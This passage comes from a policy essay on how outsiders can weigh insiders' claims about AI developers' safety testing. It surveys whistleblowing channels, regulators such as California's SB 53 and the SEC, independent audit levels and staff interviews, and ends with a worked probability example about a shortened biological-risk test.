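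The direct financial effect is also likely to be small. Suppose a former employee holds shares worth $5 million and an essay lowers the company's value by 0.1%. The loss is $5,000, too little to show that a critic was brave or to explain why someone stayed silent. The company's power over the shares could matter much more. *openai mojo*, a commentary on the company, claims that as of July 2025 OpenAI could still forbid former staff to sell their vested equity. If so, a critic risked being unable to sell shares that made up most of their wealth, which is far worse than a small fall in the price.

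A more useful disclosure would cover who pays the speaker now, whether they have a stake in a competitor or a lawsuit against the company, and whether the company can restrict their shares. Approximate amounts would be enough. Requiring speakers to publish their exact wealth would discourage some honest people from speaking and tell readers little about what those people saw. If a speaker refuses to disclose, readers should discount the claim modestly to allow for an unknown interest, but they shouldn't dismiss it.

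The disclosure rule should also cover executives and current staff who reassure the public, since they may hold much larger stakes than a person who has left. If it applied only to critics, it would mainly make criticism harder.

### The objection that checklists give false precision

A list of nine questions can make a guess look like a measurement. The intelligence grades have this problem, since "B2" looks exact but two analysts may mean different things by it. Nobody has tested how much weight each question above should get, or tried the questions on a large set of claims about AI developers that are already known to be true or false.

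An outsider should not judge a claim by adding up points for each criterion. Suppose a former evaluator makes a specific claim about how long tests took, and she has direct access, relevant expertise and no grudge, but a complete and genuine log contradicts her by showing that the tests took three weeks. She would meet most of the criteria and still be wrong. The criteria also overlap. If she produces a testing schedule, it makes her claim more specific, shows that she had access and serves as a document, but it is one piece of evidence and should change the outsider's estimate only once.

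Numbers are still useful if they are given as ranges. If an outsider starts out 45% to 70% confident in an insider's claim, and thinks the insider's schedule is three to ten times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false, the new estimate is between 71% and 96%. Reporting it as 83% would hide most of the uncertainty, and so would "probably true", which readers could take to mean anything from 55% to 95%.

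There is evidence that simple lists can improve judgement. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that adding up a few relevant factors with equal weights often predicted outcomes better than experts' overall impressions. In his examples, however, researchers could check the predictions against known results, such as students' later grades. Without such results, a list has more modest benefits for judging insider claims. The outsider can use it to ask a critic and a spokesperson the same questions, and a second reader can see which answer caused a disagreement.

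## Who can check a claim, and how

An outsider can often name the record that would settle a claim about a safety test, such as the testing log, but can't open it. Other people have access to such records, or could get it if the law or the developer allowed it. They differ in what they can obtain and in how much of it reaches the public.

| Who checks | What they can obtain | What the public usually gets |
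|---|---|---|
| The company's compliance staff | Any internal record, if managers cooperate | Nothing |
| Journalists | Whatever sources hand over | A story, sometimes with the document |
| Courts | Records and sworn testimony that bear on a lawsuit | Rulings, testimony and exhibits, except sealed ones |
| Legislatures | Records and sworn testimony, by subpoena | Hearings and reports |
| Regulators | Reports that the law requires, and records in an investigation | Penalties and yearly totals |
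| Auditors | Whatever their contract with the company allows | A summary or redacted report |
| Inspectors who interview staff | Private answers to agreed questions | A finding that the company did or didn't comply |

### The company itself

A developer can check a claim about its own tests faster than anyone else, because it has the logs and can question the testers. Many insiders also try internal channels before going outside the company, as all six whistleblowers did in the named cases AIWI collected.

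OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives staff and contractors several people to approach and an anonymous reporting line. The company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. For concerns about AI safety, compliance staff and experts instead consider whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and may pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

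Suppose an evaluator at a company with such a policy reports that five days of testing was too short. Reviewers could close the case after finding that the right executives had approved five days. If she instead reports that colleagues deliberately broke the company's safety policy, that is possible misconduct, so investigators would normally collect documents and interview people. A company that says it "reviewed the concern" may therefore never have checked the facts.

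OpenAI says it can't see the technical data that would identify an anonymous reporter, but the details in a report can still reveal who wrote it. OpenAI still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rated OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's. The group also found no appeal process, no separate route for accusations against senior leaders, and little information about how independent the compliance team is. It warned that people who had reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people report internally first, so that figure doesn't measure how dangerous internal channels are, but managers can't punish an employee for a report they don't know about.

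Anthropic's narrower policy covers only suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports go to the executive in charge of that framework, or to the company's president if they concern that executive. The executive knows the subject well but may be judging his own decisions. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no whistleblowing policy when AIWI reviewed OpenAI's in January 2026.

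A published whistleblowing policy shows only what a company promises to do with reports. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call to developers, asks them to publish outcomes too: how many reports they received and resolved, what they changed, how many reporters complained of retaliation, and what share of reporters later left the company. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, a little over half already published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

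The number of reports would be less useful than knowing how many safety concerns led to a change and whether the people who raised them left more often than their colleagues. A company would still be assessing itself, so AIWI suggests regular outside audits of its reporting system. Companies that receive only a few reports a year might have to combine several years of data to avoid identifying anyone.

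### Journalists

Journalists can't force anyone to hand over a log, but they publish more of what they learn than anyone else who checks claims. A reporter who has worked extensively with whistleblowers wrote in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that whistleblowers usually approach the media as a last resort, and that almost all had first raised the matter informally and then tried an official channel. An outsider reading such a story should therefore look for the earlier complaint, because its date and wording show what the source said before any publicity.

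Reporters can promise to protect a source's name, and many US states let them refuse to reveal it in court, but the source may still be identified. Four of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it. Those cases were famous, so the rate may differ in less well-known cases.

Named sources can face large penalties under their contracts. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, published a critical book about the company, and Meta then obtained an order that restricts what she can say. A British member of parliament said Wynn-Williams faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). Meta replied that she had signed her non-disparagement agreement voluntarily. Her public silence since then is not evidence that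 she doubts what she wrote.

The law gives sources less protection when they talk to the press than when they talk to officials. The Institute for Law and AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that a 2016 US federal law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime or other breach of law. That immunity doesn't cover disclosures to a newspaper. European Union law protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

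### Courts and legislatures

A court can order a developer to hand over its testing logs and make the testers answer questions under oath, but only if the logs matter to a lawsuit. The jury in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, for example, did not have to decide whether the company had tested its models properly. A lawsuit over an employee's dismissal may come closer to that question, because the two sides will argue about what the employee reported and whether the employee reasonably believed it.

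Judges protect secrets by sealing documents, so the public can't read them. Many disputes end in private settlements, and many employment contracts require private arbitration. An outsider may then learn that the parties have resolved the case without learning the disputed facts, such as how long the safety tests lasted.

Legislative committees can demand records, hear secrets in private and question executives in public, all without a lawsuit. But they are short of technical staff, and members may be tempted to use a hearing to score points. A whistleblower's opening statement to a committee is still only her testimony, though it becomes better evidence if the committee also obtains the schedule she describes and publishes the relevant page.

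### Regulators in California, Brussels and Washington

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow the framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

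SB 53 bans retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The protection applies only if they have reasonable grounds to think the developer has broken the act or is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Transformer notes that the act defines employees more narrowly than SB 1047, an earlier bill the governor vetoed. An older California law protects workers in general, but only if they report a suspected breach of a law or regulation.

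These limits make a developer's published promises important. An evaluator who says only that five days of testing was unwise may be describing something legal. But if the company told the public that it had tested for three weeks, that statement could be unlawful, and officials would have a reason to ask for the testing log.

SB 53 also regulates developers' internal reporting channels. According to AIWI, developers must send monthly updates to a person whose report they are investigating, report to officers and directors every quarter, and remind staff of their rights every year. Developers must also send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that the act does not specify what these summaries should contain. A summary could therefore be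 too vague to check a claim against. From 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised totals of staff reports. Outsiders could learn from these how many people complained, but not whether a particular complaint was right.

The European Union's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened an online tool for securely reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act. Under the act's timetable, from August 2026 the office can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines, and EU protection against retaliation covers people who report breaches. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool but might get little help from European employment law if her company fired her.

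The United States has no equivalent federal law. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some bipartisan support, but Congress had not passed it when AIWI reviewed US protections in January 2026. The bill would extend protection beyond California. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst who spoke to Transformer, warned that the definition of risk would matter. A law that protects reports of dangers to public health might cover a report that an AI system can help someone make a virus, but would less clearly cover a report that a system is unusually good at persuading people.

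Developers have not taken a consistent position on these laws. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections because of the risk to trade secrets, but Anthropic publicly supported SB 53.

### When a safety claim becomes a matter for the SEC

The SEC can act if a company misleads investors, including by making a false statement about safety, but it has no power to decide whether a model is safe. The statement must be material, which means a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under the main fraud rule, the SEC must also show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, though carelessness is enough under some other provisions.

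These rules applied to Anthropic's dealings with private investors even before it filed to sell shares to the public. SEC staff also review the filing, and investors who buy the shares can sue over a material falsehood in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The staff's questions and the company's answers normally become public some weeks after the review ends, so outsiders may be able to read how a developer defended a claim about its safety work.

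Suppose a developer tells investors that it completes every test in its framework before a release, but it skipped one. Investors might not care if the test concerned a minor product, but they probably would if the omission allowed a large customer to cancel its contract. A statement like "we believe our testing is adequate" is harder to challenge, because an honest opinion can be wrong without being fraudulent. It could still mislead investors if executives didn't believe it, or if they left out that their head of testing had objected in writing.

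An employee must report to the SEC to be protected under the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the agency's whistleblower programme. AIWI points out that the Supreme Court has denied this protection to people who report only inside the company. The SEC also forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep people from contacting it, a rule that OpenAI whistleblowers invoked in 2024. But the agency receives far more tips than it can pursue, so its inaction is weak evidence that a statement was true.

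### Independent audits

Auditors could check a company's claims routinely, without waiting for a complaint. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use non-public information to verify what developers say about safety and security. It describes four levels of assurance, which the table applies to a claim that a company shortened a test.

| Level | Time and access | Would auditors notice a shortened test? | Rough cost |
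|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months; use of the model, some documents, a few interviews | Only if the company's documents gave it away | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months; samples of testing logs, decision records, interviews across teams | Probably, if their sample included that test | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; any record and any relevant employee | Very likely, unless the deception was elaborate | Several million dollars a year |
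| 4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Almost certainly, even if the company tried to hide it | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026 they considered the third and fourth levels not yet feasible. They acknowledge that the cost estimates are very uncertain.

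At the first level, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At the second, they repeat some of the company's tests, compare written rules with what staff did, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can still miss a problem outside their sample, or a determined fraud. An outsider who reads that a developer "passed an audit" therefore needs to know the audit's level and what the auditors examined.

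Auditors could protect secrets by working on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and by letting only some of the team see the most sensitive material. The board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors sometimes do, which would make it harder for the company to benefit from withholding a log.

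The safeguards Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors' independence include disclosure of financial ties, limits on how much an auditor earns from one client, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a ban on payment that depends on the audit's result. But auditors who want to be hired again still have a reason to please the developer. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to find other ways of paying auditors, and the third level of their proposal would require the money to come from someone other than the developer. They also propose a body to supervise auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

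Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they may benefit if developers adopt it. But they list what each level can't detect, which is some reason to think they are not overselling the idea.

### Private interviews

Interviews with staff can show whether a developer's logs are accurate. Arms-control inspectors already use interviews, and Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview people who work at a facility. The US nuclear regulator goes further and has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

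*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to agreements between countries that don't trust each other. A developer would regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so managers couldn't tell who had reported something. Inside, an employee could read the company's declarations about her own work and say whether they were accurate. The two sides would agree on the permitted questions beforehand, and the company could ask its staff afterwards whether the inspectors had pressed them for secrets.

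Inspectors could use the same arrangement to test an ordinary safety report, and outsiders would learn much more from the answers than from public silence. If inspectors privately ask ten testers how long the tests took and all ten say three weeks, fear is less likely to explain their agreement than it would be to explain their silence in public.

Interviews fail if everyone who knows the truth is willing to lie. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, but far fewer people may know the schedule of any one test, and a company could choose those people for their loyalty. Fewer still may know it as AI does more of the work. Polygraphs don't solve this problem, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

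Scher also suggests having at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way. A developer could do something similar for safety reports by having the people who ran each test sign a statement of its dates. These statements would still be testimony, but they would come from identifiable people with direct access to the tests.

### A whistleblower office for AI

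None of the official bodies described so far exists mainly to investigate tips about AI. Beri and Baker propose an office for that purpose. It would accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, keep its computers secure, and advise people who are unsure whether what they saw is illegal. The law would forbid retaliation, and people who received violent threats could enter witness protection. The office would also need publicity so that insiders know it exists.

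Beri and Baker propose giving whistleblowers a share of any penalty, either the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays or perhaps more. The reward must be smaller than the penalty, or an employee and a company could stage a violation and split the profit. Penalties would also have to be large for the reward to offset what an employee might lose by speaking out. A 30% share of the maximum SB 53 penalty for one violation would be $300,000, while Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to give up shares worth about $1.7 million.

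Their proposal focuses more on attracting tips than on investigating them. To investigate them, the office could borrow from qui tam suits, which begin with a sealed complaint and a written account of the evidence. Officials could then decide which logs to request before the company knew that anyone had complained. The insider would have to commit to specific facts at the start, and the office would have to reach a decision.

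An AI office should avoid the long delays of those suits, because a developer may replace its models several times in two years. The office could have, for example, 60 days to secure the records and six months to reach a decision. It could then publish a short notice stating whether it had examined the records, even if it took no action. This would let outsiders distinguish a complaint that officials had checked and rejected from one that nobody had opened.

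### Cost, weak tips, leaks and capture

Price is a weak reason for the largest developers to refuse an audit. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A small company would have much more trouble paying the same bill. Audits also take time from the engineers who know the systems best, and there may not be enough qualified auditors for every developer.

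Weak tips are a more serious problem for a whistleblower office. Beri and Baker cite a criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. With 25,000 tips, each person would have to read two or three every working day and would have little time to investigate any. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do harm mainly when officials act on them, so a careful office can tolerate many. But reading them still takes time away from the true ones. An office could reduce this problem by guaranteeing an investigation only for sworn complaints with evidence and sorting anonymous tips more quickly. Relators filed fewer than 1,300 qui tam suits in their record year, probably in part because filing one takes a lawyer and a lot of work.

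Leaks could harm the public as well as the company. The Institute for Law and AI warns that if the law protected every disclosure, a company could hire a rival's employee to obtain the rival's model weights. Publishing the details of a model's dangerous ability could help someone copy it. Confidential reports to officials reduce these risks, although hackers may target the office that stores them. An auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another.

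Capture means that a body comes to serve the people it is supposed to check. An auditor may want another contract, an official may hope for a job at a developer, and a compliance officer reports to the executives she investigates. Politicians could also direct an office against companies they dislike, and an office whose budget depends on finding violations has a reason to exaggerate them.

Using several checks makes capture less damaging, because a claim that one body suppresses can still come out through another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended whistleblower protections, outside evaluations and public reporting together. But companies may resist if all the checks are introduced at once. Beri and Baker note that developers could cite a very generous whistleblower programme as a reason to refuse audits, and suggest that expanding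 such a programme gradually may be better.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose the evaluator in the earlier examples still works for the company, a large Californian developer that has filed to sell shares. In its latest safety report, the company says staff spent three weeks testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. She knows they spent only five days and tested an earlier version. An outsider who hasn't heard about this thinks there is a 20% chance that the company cut the tests short.

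An outsider learns nothing from the insider's first steps, which are to consult her own lawyer and write down the dates, the testers' names and where the company keeps the schedule.

She must then decide whether to use the company's anonymous line. A report would give managers a chance to correct the mistake and later show that she had complained before any quarrel. It would also warn anyone who wanted to alter the log, so she might reasonably skip this step. The outsider will learn something only if the company publishes a correction. That would nearly settle the matter, because the company would be admitting something against its own interest.

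Her best official route is the California attorney general, who can demand the log. SB 53 should protect her because her claim concerns a false statement about catastrophic risk and her job is to assess such risks. If the company repeated the three-week claim to investors, she can also send her account to the SEC. The outsider still has no new evidence and should keep their estimate at 20%.

Some months later, the attorney general announces an investigation into the safety report. If such an announcement is four times as likely when a company has cut its tests short as when it hasn't, the outsider's estimate rises to 50%. Many investigations stay confidential, so the outsider might not learn of one until it ends.

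Under pressure, the company hires auditors. Suppose a limited audit would detect a shortened test 30% of the time and a moderate audit 80% of the time. If the auditors find nothing wrong, the estimated probability that the test was shortened falls to 41% after a limited audit and 17% after a moderate one. If the moderate audit instead finds logs showing five days of testing, and auditors would report this by mistake only 1% of the time, the probability rises to about 99%.

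If the officials never announce anything and the company refuses an audit, the insider can still go to a journalist, though with less legal protection. If she gives her name, an outsider would have a specific claim from someone with direct access, and could reasonably start with a 45% to 70% probability that it is true. That probability would rise considerably if the journalist had authenticated a copy of the schedule.

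Even if an audit confirmed the five days, it would not show whether five days was too few. The auditors could help answer that by running the missing tests and publishing, in general terms, whether they found a danger the company had missed.
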